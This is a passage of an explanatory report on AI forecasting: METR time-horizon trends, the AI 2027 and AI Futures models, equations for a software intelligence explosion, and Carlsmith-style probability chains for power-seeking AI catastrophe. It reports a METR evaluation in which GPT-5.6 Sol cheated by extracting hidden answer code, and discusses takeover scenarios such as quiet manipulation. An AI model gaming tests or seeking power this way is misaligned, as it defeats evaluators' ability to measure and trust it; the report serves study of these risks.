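The horizon must grow 1,000-fold to get from 15 minutes to a target of 1.5 working months (250 hours), which takes 10.0 doublings. Reaching ten working years (20,000 hours) takes 16.3 doublings. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon reaches the first target in 45 months and the second in 73.

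Lifland and Jurkovic also considered a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. Adding up this series gives:

time = T0(1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1

T0 is the length of the first doubling. If T0 is 4.5 months, the wait for 1.5 working months falls to 29 months and the wait for ten working years falls to 37 months. The table gives the waits, in months from March 2025, for this and other rates of change.

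| Each doubling takes | 1.5 working months | 10 working years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 71 | 168 | never |
| the same time | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% less time | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% less time | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% less time | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Lifland gave constant doubling times a 45% chance, shrinking ones 45% and lengthening ones 10%. Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. The model then adds a median of 4 months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts 1.2 months because companies have better systems internally than they have released. With shrinking doubling times and Jurkovic's target, the total is 32 months, or November 2027. The full model also accounts for AI speeding up AI research, which makes the dates earlier.

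The last column of the table follows from the formula. As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total time can never exceed T0 ÷ 0.1, which is 45 months. Turning the formula round gives the horizon after t months:

horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

The formula gives about 1.5 working months after 29 months, about 240 working years after 40 months, and more than nine million working years after 44. At 45 months the result is infinite, and after that the formula has no meaningful answer because it requires a fractional power of a negative number. The simulation stops when it reaches the target, so it never reaches that point, but the growth toward infinity still affects the earlier dates.

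The target and the starting point both matter much less if each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. Moving from Jurkovic's target to Lifland's adds 28 months if doubling time is constant, but only 8 if it shrinks. If the horizon had begun at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, reaching a target of 1.5 working months would take about 17 years with a constant doubling time, but still under 45 months with a shrinking one.

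### The dispute over its shape

In 2025, a computational physicist checked this model's code against the write-up and ran the curve backwards as well as forwards. The physicist objected to giving so much weight to one particular curve, not to the idea that progress might speed up.

One complaint was that the model drew most inputs from ranges but fixed the 10% reduction and the 15-minute start in every run. In the table, changing the reduction from 10% to 5% adds 14 months to the wait for Lifland's target. Lifland accepted the point about the reduction and replaced the fixed value with a range in a May 2025 update. That moved the horizon model's median by only about a month. A range around 10% includes both faster and slower curves, so it mainly widens the forecast.

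The critic also thought the evidence for the curve was weak. Lifland and Jurkovic had pointed to the faster doublings since 2024, but those could equally reflect a single shift to a faster steady rate, or a temporary boost from training AI systems to act as agents. The two had also argued that companies were releasing systems sooner after training them. The critic replied that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland withdrew the argument.

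Their main conceptual argument survived. Lifland thinks that as tasks get longer, further increases in length demand fewer new skills, so going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Under the 10% rule, moving from one working month to two takes 37% less time than moving from one day to two. The critic doubted that this is true of people, and doubted it even more of AI, because training data contains many more worked examples of short jobs than of long ones. A tutorial might be enough for a week's job, but a year's job might need someone with years of experience.

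Lifland's update gave the curve a 25% chance of starting immediately and a growing chance of starting as horizons lengthen, which moved the median about five months later. The critic thought a delayed start made little sense, because the recent acceleration could no longer count as evidence for the curve. Lifland replied that his argument had always been strongest at long horizons. The delay fits that argument better, but it also puts the important part of the curve beyond any data.

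In the most telling exercise, the critic fitted two accelerating curves to METR's record. One was the AI 2027 type, with each doubling taking 8.4% less time than the last, and the other never reached infinity. Each had three adjustable numbers, and they fitted the 11 data points almost equally well. By 2030 the first curve gave an infinite horizon, while the second gave a horizon of a few months. METR's preference for an exponential over a hyperbola doesn't show which curve is right, since neither is a plain hyperbola.

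Lifland agreed that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary and that the model should ideally include several. He still found the alternative curve less plausible than his own, assuming that progress is superexponential at all. He and Kokotajlo also defended modelling effects that nobody can yet measure, arguing that leaving out an important effect is also a guess. Their argument seems right, but it doesn't justify choosing Lifland's curve over other accelerating ones. The critic's exercise shows that the data available in 2025 weren't enough to choose between them, so much of the forecast's precision came from judgement.

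### Stage 1 of the AI Futures Model

Stage 1 of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model covers the period up to the automated coder. The model still relies on METR's trend, but the time horizon now depends on effective compute instead of calendar date. It combines the two approaches by using the benchmark to set the training requirement, which Cotra had estimated from biology.

Plotting the horizon against effective compute instead of dates matters when growth in computing slows. In an invented example, each doubling of the horizon requires 0.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, a doubling takes 3.6 months, and if that growth rate halves, it takes 7.2 months. A trend plotted against dates would miss this slowdown. The AI Futures team expects limits on chips, energy, investment and recruitment to slow growth at some point.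 Its lower projections for computing power and staff made its date for the superhuman coder about a year later than in the AI 2027 model.

Two other additions can bend the trend upwards. One is the automation of AI research, which raises effective compute faster than human researchers would alone. The other is the old idea that doublings get easier, now expressed as each one needing less effective compute than the last. The model's developers keep this idea because they think AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which they take to mean that the horizon must become infinite at some point. That doesn't quite follow under METR's definition, because METR scores an AI on whether it succeeds, not on whether it beats a person, and the horizon stays finite as long as success keeps falling with task length. Lifland and Jurkovic had acknowledged this in a footnote to the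 earlier model. Visitors to the new model's website can choose a plain exponential or a slowing trend instead.

Kokotajlo tested how much the choice of curve matters. With a purely exponential trend and everything else fixed, the model's date for his automated coder moved from 2029 to 2034. With an exponential that doubles about every four months, the date was 2030. The slope and the shape therefore matter about equally to his forecast. He added that keeping everything else fixed might not be justified, because someone who changes their mind about the curve should probably also rethink what horizon an automated coder would need.

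He was also unsure whether the recent acceleration was the start of a superexponential rise. He leaned against it because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, including some where nobody expects a superexponential trend. A simpler explanation is that companies began using much more computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts. They can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning at the same pace once it takes up most of the training budget.

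The best-measured input in Stage 1 is METR's record of past horizons. The authors chose the target horizon and the strength of the superexponential effect by judgement, and future growth in computing power and staff is a projection. They also assumed that training data improves at the same rate as algorithms.

The effect of automation was also poorly measured when the model was built. Researchers at Anthropic reported that AI had more than doubled their productivity, but a separate METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Better evidence came in November 2026, when METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its systems at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to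 AI. Anthropic removed from the published review most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

### When the benchmark runs out of tasks

A logistic fit needs tasks that the AI fails. If a system solves nearly everything in the suite, the data contain little evidence of where its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimated horizon can be almost anything. METR had this problem in the first half of 2026.

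*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra had joined METR, revisits her January prediction that the record 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought that too cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. But she didn't take the 12 hours literally. METR's suite has few very long tasks, and their human completion times are more often guesses. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

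METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was even less certain, because the system often cheated. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public system it had tested with the same agent software. It usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

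METR didn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The lowest and highest are more than 4.5 doublings apart, so at four months per doubling, the choice of how to treat cheating alone makes a difference of about a year and a half of progress. Each treatment is defensible, because cheating leaves open whether the system could have done the job. The newest part of the trend, which should be the most informative for forecasters, is therefore the least certain.

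In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would largely have given up by 2027, because each doubling of the horizon makes tasks take longer to build and more expensive for people to complete. Instead, METR extended the suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, they added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

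The AI systems did worse where the work needed judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The systems also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A forecast based on tasks that a computer can mark would not reflect these weaknesses, even though designing good tests is part of AI research. Each new task also needs a length, meaning the time a person would take to do it. Newsroom America describes the longest lengths as estimated, so some of the added range probably depends on judgement.

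Data from inside AI companies offers another check on benchmark trends. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues, partly from OpenAI's internal measurements, that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

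A logistic curve through each pair of figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October. Both are much shorter than even the lowest of METR's three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Naam seems right about the level. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon on the same curves barely moves, from about 13 minutes to 16, although these values are far below the task lengths measured. Naam's complaint about slow growth concerns the 80% horizon. The horizon on real research may therefore be following the trend at 50% reliability but falling behind at 80%, the level the AI 2027 model used.

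The AI Futures Project has since reduced its dependence on a single trend. In mid-2026 it began combining three methods of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, with each forecaster choosing the weights. One method is a three-parameter model of uplift. Kokotajlo had wanted to extrapolate uplift in December 2025 but lacked the data. Uplift is difficult to measure too. In informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, employees estimated that the latest system let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated their answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

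## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

Uplift matters to forecasts partly because it can compound. AI that speeds up AI research helps to produce better AI, which speeds up the research further. But researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so each later one takes more effort. Whether a forecast has takeoff lasting months or decades depends mostly on which effect is assumed to be stronger.

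The Full Takeoff Model includes this loop along with investment and better chips. The loop is easier to follow on its own, in a case where AI already does all the research and the supply of chips stays fixed. Any speed-up in that case comes from software alone.

### The research equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, apply it to AI software, by which they mean algorithms, data and everything else that improves AI apart from more computing power:

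growth rate of S = a × R^λ ÷ S^β

S is the level of software, R is the research effort put into improving it, and a is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.25, then once software is 16 times better, the same research effort produces half as much growth.

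With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays constant and growth slows down. AI changes this because better software supplies more research labour. Davidson and Houlden split research effort into cognitive labour L and computing power for experiments C:

R = L^α × C^(1 − α)

Here α is the relative importance of labour. Once AI does all the research, L grows in proportion to S. If C stays fixed, the growth rate of software is then proportional to:

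S^(λα − β)

Growth therefore speeds up as software improves if λα is greater than β. Davidson and Houlden express this as a single number, the returns to software research:

r = λα ÷ β

Without extra hardware, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Their median values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, which give an r of 1.2. At these values, each doubling of software raises the pace by 23% through the extra labour and cuts it by 16% because ideas are harder to find, for a net gain of about 3.5%.

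So full automation isn't enough for an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that there may be none if ideas get harder to find quickly enough. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued otherwise in 1965, writing that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an explosion.

β is easy to leave out by accident. The AI 2027 timelines model treated a permanent doubling of research speed as a permanent doubling of the growth rate, an assumption its developers hadn't noticed they were making. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains that correcting this and lowering the uplift expected from early AI together moved the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder about two years later.

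### Computing power for experiments

AI can supply labour, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

In the equation, a greater need for experiments means a lower α. With λ and β at their median values, r would be 2.4 if experiments needed no computing power, which corresponds to an α of 1. When α is 0.5, r is 1.2, and when α is below about 0.42, r is below 1.

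The need for experiments also limits how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which supplies 900 times as much labour. In their equation, the 30 copies multiply the pace of progress by 2.8 and the faster thinking multiplies it by 5.5, making progress about 15 times as fast overall.

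Even that may be too generous, because under this equation more labour can always make up for scarce computing power, though with diminishing returns. The AI Futures Model uses a different formula, in which even unlimited coding labour gives only a finite speed-up. A reader's summary posted under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives the forecasters' 90% range for that ceiling as 2 to 201 times, so it could be a very tight constraint or almost none.

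There is a little evidence about smaller changes. AI researchers interviewed for AI 2027 thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. Davidson and Houlden's equation gives a similar slowdown of 50% at its median values. But with 900 times as much labour on the same chips, each unit of labour has a 900th of the computing power, and nobody has worked under those conditions.

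### Ten doublings

Small differences in r have large effects over time. To see this, count doublings of research uplift, meaning the factor by which AI speeds up research at a given level of software. One doubling of uplift takes more than three doublings of software at the median values above, so the two kinds of doubling aren't interchangeable. Each doubling of uplift takes b times as long as the one before, where:

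b = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table adds up ten doublings in the same way as for the AI 2027 curve, with a first doubling of 6 months.

| r | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.06 | 0.7 times as long as the last | 19 months | 1 week |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 38 months | 2 months |
| 1 | the same time | 5 years | 6 months |
| 0.79 | 1.2 times as long | 13 years | 2.6 years |

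The top row, like the AI 2027 curve, reaches infinity in a finite time, here 20 months. In the bottom row, AI still improves without limit, but far more slowly.

Both estimates come from the same group of forecasters. The 0.7 is roughly the ratio in AI 2027's takeoff model of April 2025, and the 1.2 is Lifland's median in the AI Futures Model eight months later.

### Davidson and Houlden's estimate

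Researchers can estimate r from historical data, because r is also the number of times software doubles when the total research put into it doubles. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's study of image-recognition software, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They then make five adjustments.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
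|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.4 |
| More efficient training can also produce more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods improve AI after training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger hardware, with its own easy improvements to find | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The first adjustment multiplies r by 2. Davidson and Houlden chose a figure between the estimates from two weak sources, small machine-learning experiments that suggested about 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggested about 2.5. With the other steps unchanged, using 1.7 would have given an r of 1.02, which means almost no acceleration, while using 2.5 would have given 1.5, which means clear acceleration.

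They allow for this with a wide range of 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 58% of that spread lies above 1, which gives their "probably (~60%)" chance of acceleration.

Two other inputs matter a lot. One is how much faster software progress becomes when full automation arrives. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, based on several rough methods, including a survey of five researchers. The other is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They assume that the first AI to automate all research will take 10^28 FLOP to train, compared with 10^24 for a person's learning up to age 30. They then guess how much more efficient than human learning any method could be, for a total possible improvement of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. In the forum discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of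 them accepted that the real uncertainty about this limit is much wider than the simulation's range. A wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

In 57% of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, software improvements alone produce at least three years of AI progress in one year, and in 18% they produce at least ten. A year of progress here means a year at the overall pace of 2020 to 2024, which included the effect of growing hardware. They advise taking at most the first digit of each result seriously.

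They assume that software has been doubling every three months and accounts for half of AI progress, so three years of progress from software alone takes 24 doublings. With the median inputs, their equations give 11 days for the first doubling after an eightfold speed-up. At that pace, all 24 would take nine months. In the model they take about ten, because r falls below 1 after eight doublings. The loop therefore sustains the faster pace here but hardly raises it. If the AI workforce stayed at its original size, the 24 doublings would take about ten years, even with no limit on software.

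The simulation probably starts with too large a jump, since weaker AI would already have made some of the easy improvements. It also leaves out growth in computing power after automation, which makes the simulated progress too slow. Davidson and Houlden ran a version in which the speed-up builds gradually and reached the same broad conclusion.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

In the AI Futures Model, the loop comes after Stage 1, which ends with the automated coder. Stage 2 ends with the superhuman AI researcher, whose research taste matches the best human's. Taste here includes choosing experiments, setting research directions and learning from results. Stage 3 ends with superintelligence.

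The change of focus from coding to taste follows from the shortage of computing power. An AI that can write the code for any experiment immediately still has to wait for chips to run it. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it keeps helping when faster coding no longer does. The model multiplies the two:

research effort = research taste × rate of experiments

According to the reader's summary, the median human researcher has a taste of 1 and one at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7. In the model, AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, so average taste rises slowly at first and faster once everyone relies on the AI's judgement.

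After that, if taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, taste alone produces acceleration when m is greater than β. Lifland's median values are about 0.25 for m and 0.32 for β, so each doubling of uplift takes 20% longer than the last. But his ranges are wide, and in 38% of the simulations the doublings get shorter. In 17% they shorten at least as sharply as in AI 2027.

These figures describe a loop driven only by taste. The full model also includes growing computing power and some further gains from coding, so superintelligence can arrive fairly soon even when the taste loop slows down. The median simulation takes about five years to go from the automated coder to superintelligence, much less than one might expect from the 13 years in the table.

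Davidson and Houlden give the loop about a 60% chance of accelerating, and Lifland gives it about 38%. Those probabilities aren't very far apart, even though Lifland's median has the loop slowing. The more important disagreement is about what to measure. Davidson and Houlden use trends in software efficiency, for which there is at least some data, but they have to convert every improvement into an equivalent number of extra researchers, which Lifland and his colleagues consider an unnatural unit. Lifland and his colleagues' own model seems closer to how research works, but there is less evidence for its most important number, how quickly AI taste improves. They estimated it from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures.

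The model also has to extrapolate research taste far beyond any human's. If taste keeps growing exponentially with each standard deviation above the median researcher, an AI nine standard deviations up would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable as the median researcher's. The reader who wrote the summary did not know whether that was realistic. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and thinks disputes over how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about individual inputs.

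All of these figures date from December 2025, and the AI Futures Project published an update in November 2026, titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. In the December model, simulations with early dates also tended to have fast takeoffs. Of the simulations in which the superhuman coder arrived in 2027, 35% had doublings that shortened more sharply than in the AI 2027 scenario, about twice the share in all simulations.

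### Evidence on research speed

In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Because of the random assignment, the trial is good evidence about the effect of early-2025 tools on that kind of work. It doesn't help to estimate r, because it didn't measure how the developers' work affected the next generation of AI.

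Newer figures are much higher but come from weaker methods. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in a 2026 METR survey put their own productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and that Anthropic's staff put theirs at about 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview.

Records of AI use don't rely on self-reports, but they don't measure research progress either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from copying short pieces of code from chatbots to using agents that sometimes write entire files. Code merged per engineer at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though some of the extra code may be worth little. An OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Researchers presumably find the tools worth using, but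 spending is an input to research, so it doesn't show how much progress results.

METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its systems at about twice its earlier pace. This is closer to the input these models use, since it covers the company's overall progress. But one speed-up doesn't show whether the next will take more or less time, which depends on r.

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the strength of the whole loop. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and find that acceleration sustains itself if this product is greater than 1:

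return to research × research effort gained per index point × index points gained from better algorithms

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs both roughly triple each year, so this term is about 1. The third term is about 6.5, the number of points gained when effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. For the product of the three terms to exceed 1, the second must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

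Nobody has measured that second term directly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any uplift. If uplift had risen over those 16 points from nothing to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, each point would have added about 9%, and the product would be about 0.6. This product corresponds to r for today's partly automated research, so it doesn't contradict a value of 1.2 after full automation.

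The calculation can't show that the loop is currently too weak, because the threshold depends heavily on the first term. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a study of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Cunningham and colleagues also give two estimates for all improvements in methods, 3.5 and 10 times a year. With the tenfold estimate and the same growth in inputs, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. On the other hand, a fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and research inputs may now be growing much faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

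In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose". They say the most uncertain link is how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as AI becomes more capable, and they don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their paper also describes a slower loop in which better AI earns revenue that pays for more chips, so progress could speed up even if the software loop is too weak to do it alone.

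In an Anthropic comparison cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. This suggests that AI's research taste is improving, but it doesn't measure how much more progress the better decisions produce, which the AI Futures Model needs as an input.

METR used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible to test whether AI could find improvements by itself. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, started from a highly optimised version and made only small contributions. The test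 measures progress directly instead of relying on opinions, but it covers a small problem where a computer can check every answer.

Early success on such problems could also mislead. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar reason to expect temporary spurts of progress. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one of them, training can never become more than twice as efficient. A few months of fast progress therefore wouldn't show that r is above 1.

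AI companies could narrow down several of these inputs. No public data shows what share of their research budgets they spend on running AI, which Cunningham and colleagues need for both of the first two terms. To learn how far labour can replace computing power, a company could give its teams random amounts of each, though that would be expensive. It could more cheaply ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

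## Calculators that multiply the probabilities of catastrophe

Timeline and takeoff models produce dates. To estimate the probability of a disaster, forecasters also have to estimate how likely people are to build dangerous systems, deploy them and lose control of them. They have no trend to extend for these steps, so they estimate a probability for each one and multiply the results.

For two steps, the rule is:

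probability that both happen = probability of the first × probability of the second if the first happens

A longer chain works the same way. The steps don't have to be independent, because each estimate should already account for any connection with the earlier steps.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Several calculators use the chain from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The table shows Carlsmith's original estimates and how many of 1,000 imagined futures remain after each step.

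| Step, if all the earlier ones happen | Estimate | Futures left |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans strategically and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 650 |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 520 |
| It is much harder to build versions that don't seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 208 |
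| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 135 |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 54 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% | 51 |

Before rounding, the product is 5.1%.

The third estimate is low because developers only need an AI that doesn't seek power in the situations it actually meets. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build an AI that would never seek power under any circumstances, but he was much less sure how hard it is to meet this weaker requirement. The fourth estimate is higher because it assumes that flawed systems are already tempting to deploy. The fifth is lower because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of humanity losing all power.

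Carlsmith didn't put much trust in the total. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he entered low and high values for the steps, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10% but left the six original numbers in the report. Treating the first step as certain gives only 7.9%, so a change of mind about timelines can't explain the whole revision. Small increases in several steps could, since raising the first five estimates to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% doubles the total.

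### Two interactive versions

One online tool displays the chain as a Sankey plot, a diagram in which each band's width shows its share of the total. It starts with Carlsmith's numbers, which visitors can replace with their own, and restates the result in a form that is easier to picture. With his numbers, the widest bands leading away from disaster branch off at the first step (350 futures in 1,000) and the third (312).

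The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project built a larger version in the modelling software Analytica. Visitors set six sliders and can compare their total with the totals of the experts Open Philanthropy asked to review Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' totals vary enormously, with a median of about 9%. A few reviewers have no total because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's steps.

The Analytica model also lets visitors give weight to "outside view" arguments, which rely on the record of similar predictions or events instead of the steps of the prediction itself. One argument for a lower probability is that well-argued predictions of catastrophe have been wrong before. One for a higher probability is that humans displaced less intelligent species, so a more intelligent AI might displace humans. If the chain gives 5%, the outside view gives 1%, and the visitor gives the chain three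 times as much weight, a simple weighted average is 4%. With equal weights, which participants in a workshop on the model preferred, the average is 3%.

### Objections to the chain

Visitors may not treat the estimates as conditional, because it is hard to imagine that something you doubt has happened and then rethink everything that follows. A visitor who shares all of Carlsmith's beliefs but enters the overall chance of reaching each step would enter 65%, 52%, 21%, 14%, 5.4% and 5.1%. The product is about 0.003%, nearly 2,000 times lower than Carlsmith's 5.1%.

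A long chain of steps may also lower the final probability simply by being long, a problem that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone who never gives any step more than 90% can't get a final probability above about 53% from six steps, or about 12% from twenty, however strong the evidence.

Carlsmith replies that some events do depend on many conditions, and that a short argument can hide them. He also tried a version with three steps, estimated at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. Any future that meets all six original conditions also meets these three, so the shorter version should have given at least the 5.1% he got from six steps. The comparison shows no sign that the extra steps lowered his answer, but it is a weak test because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

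Some researchers reverse the chain and treat disaster as what happens unless several things go right. Nate Soares argues that survival requires a long list of successes because many groups will be working on advanced AI and any one of them could cause the catastrophe. A consistent person would get the same risk from either chain, but people who tend to answer "probably" would not. Someone who gives 80% to each of six steps towards disaster gets a 26% chance of disaster, but giving 80% to each of six steps towards survival leaves a 74% chance of disaster. The survival chain has its own weakness, since humanity has survived earlier dangers without meeting any fixed list of conditions.

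A chain also leaves out every route that skips one of its steps. Somebody might build a power-seeking AI out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The adjusted figure still excludes catastrophes people cause by using AI as a weapon.

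The wording of the steps can also be ambiguous. A commenter on the Sankey tool complained that its question about what misaligned systems "would" do could refer to a typical system or to any system at all. If the world contains 10,000 such systems and each has an independent 1% chance of causing great damage, at least one almost certainly will. If they are all copies of one system, they may all behave well or all behave badly, and the chance could stay near 1%. Carlsmith's own wording, "some deployed" systems, avoids this ambiguity.

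His third step is harder to repair. It can be true in a world where careful developers have safe AI and reckless ones don't, and where the safe AI might help stop the rest. An estimate for the fourth step therefore has to average over very different worlds. The workshop participants also found that the $1 trillion threshold fits badly with a quiet takeover through manipulation, which might do little visible damage before it succeeded.

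### "Dissolving" AI risk

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates accepts the chain but argues that people misjudge the effect of uncertainty at every step. Bates, whose background is in health economics, surveyed 42 people from online communities that often discuss AI risk. The questions follow Carlsmith's steps but assume that AGI has been invented, set no deadline, and exclude catastrophes that someone deliberately orders the AI to cause. The average answers were 97%, 73%, 63%, 85%, 57% and 87%, which multiply to 18.7%. When Bates asked for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%.

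Bates then ran a simulation 5,000 times. In each run, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers, so a single run could combine the views of six people. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilisations. Bates's headline result was a risk of 1.6%. The risk was below 3% in more than half of the runs and 50% or more in about 5% of them.

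The results cluster at the low end because a high draw can't make up for a low one. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a draw of 100% for the last step leaves the product at 1.3%.

The 1.6% also depends on the kind of average. Bates used the geometric mean of odds. This means converting each probability to odds (20% becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25), multiplying the odds from all the runs, taking the nth root, where n is the number of runs, and converting the result back to a probability. A few results close to zero lower this average a lot.

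### Which average answers the question?

A made-up example with two steps shows the difference. Each step is equally likely to have a 1% or an 81% chance of happening, and the two chances are independent of each other. That gives four equally likely combinations.

| First step | Second step | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 81% | 0.81% |
| 81% | 1% | 0.81% |
| 81% | 81% | 65.61% |

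The mean of the last column is 16.8% and the median is 0.8%. The geometric mean of odds is about 1.1%.

In 10,000 hypothetical worlds, with 2,500 in each row, about 1,640 catastrophes would happen in the bottom row and about 41 in the other three rows together, which makes 1,681 in all, or 16.8%. This mean is the probability of a catastrophe, and it is the number to use when deciding how much to spend on preventing one. The median is the level of risk we would be as likely to end up above as below if we learned the true chance of each step. We would probably find that the risk was under 1%, but until we learn those chances, the probability of a catastrophe is 16.8%.

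By the same reasoning, the probability of catastrophe that follows from Bates's simulation is the ordinary mean of the runs, which is about 9.6%, rather than the 1.6% given by the geometric mean of odds. Bates gave the 9.6% figure in a discussion of the essay. Bates had chosen the geometric mean of odds because it often works well for combining several people's forecasts, but wasn't sure there was a principled reason to prefer either average here.

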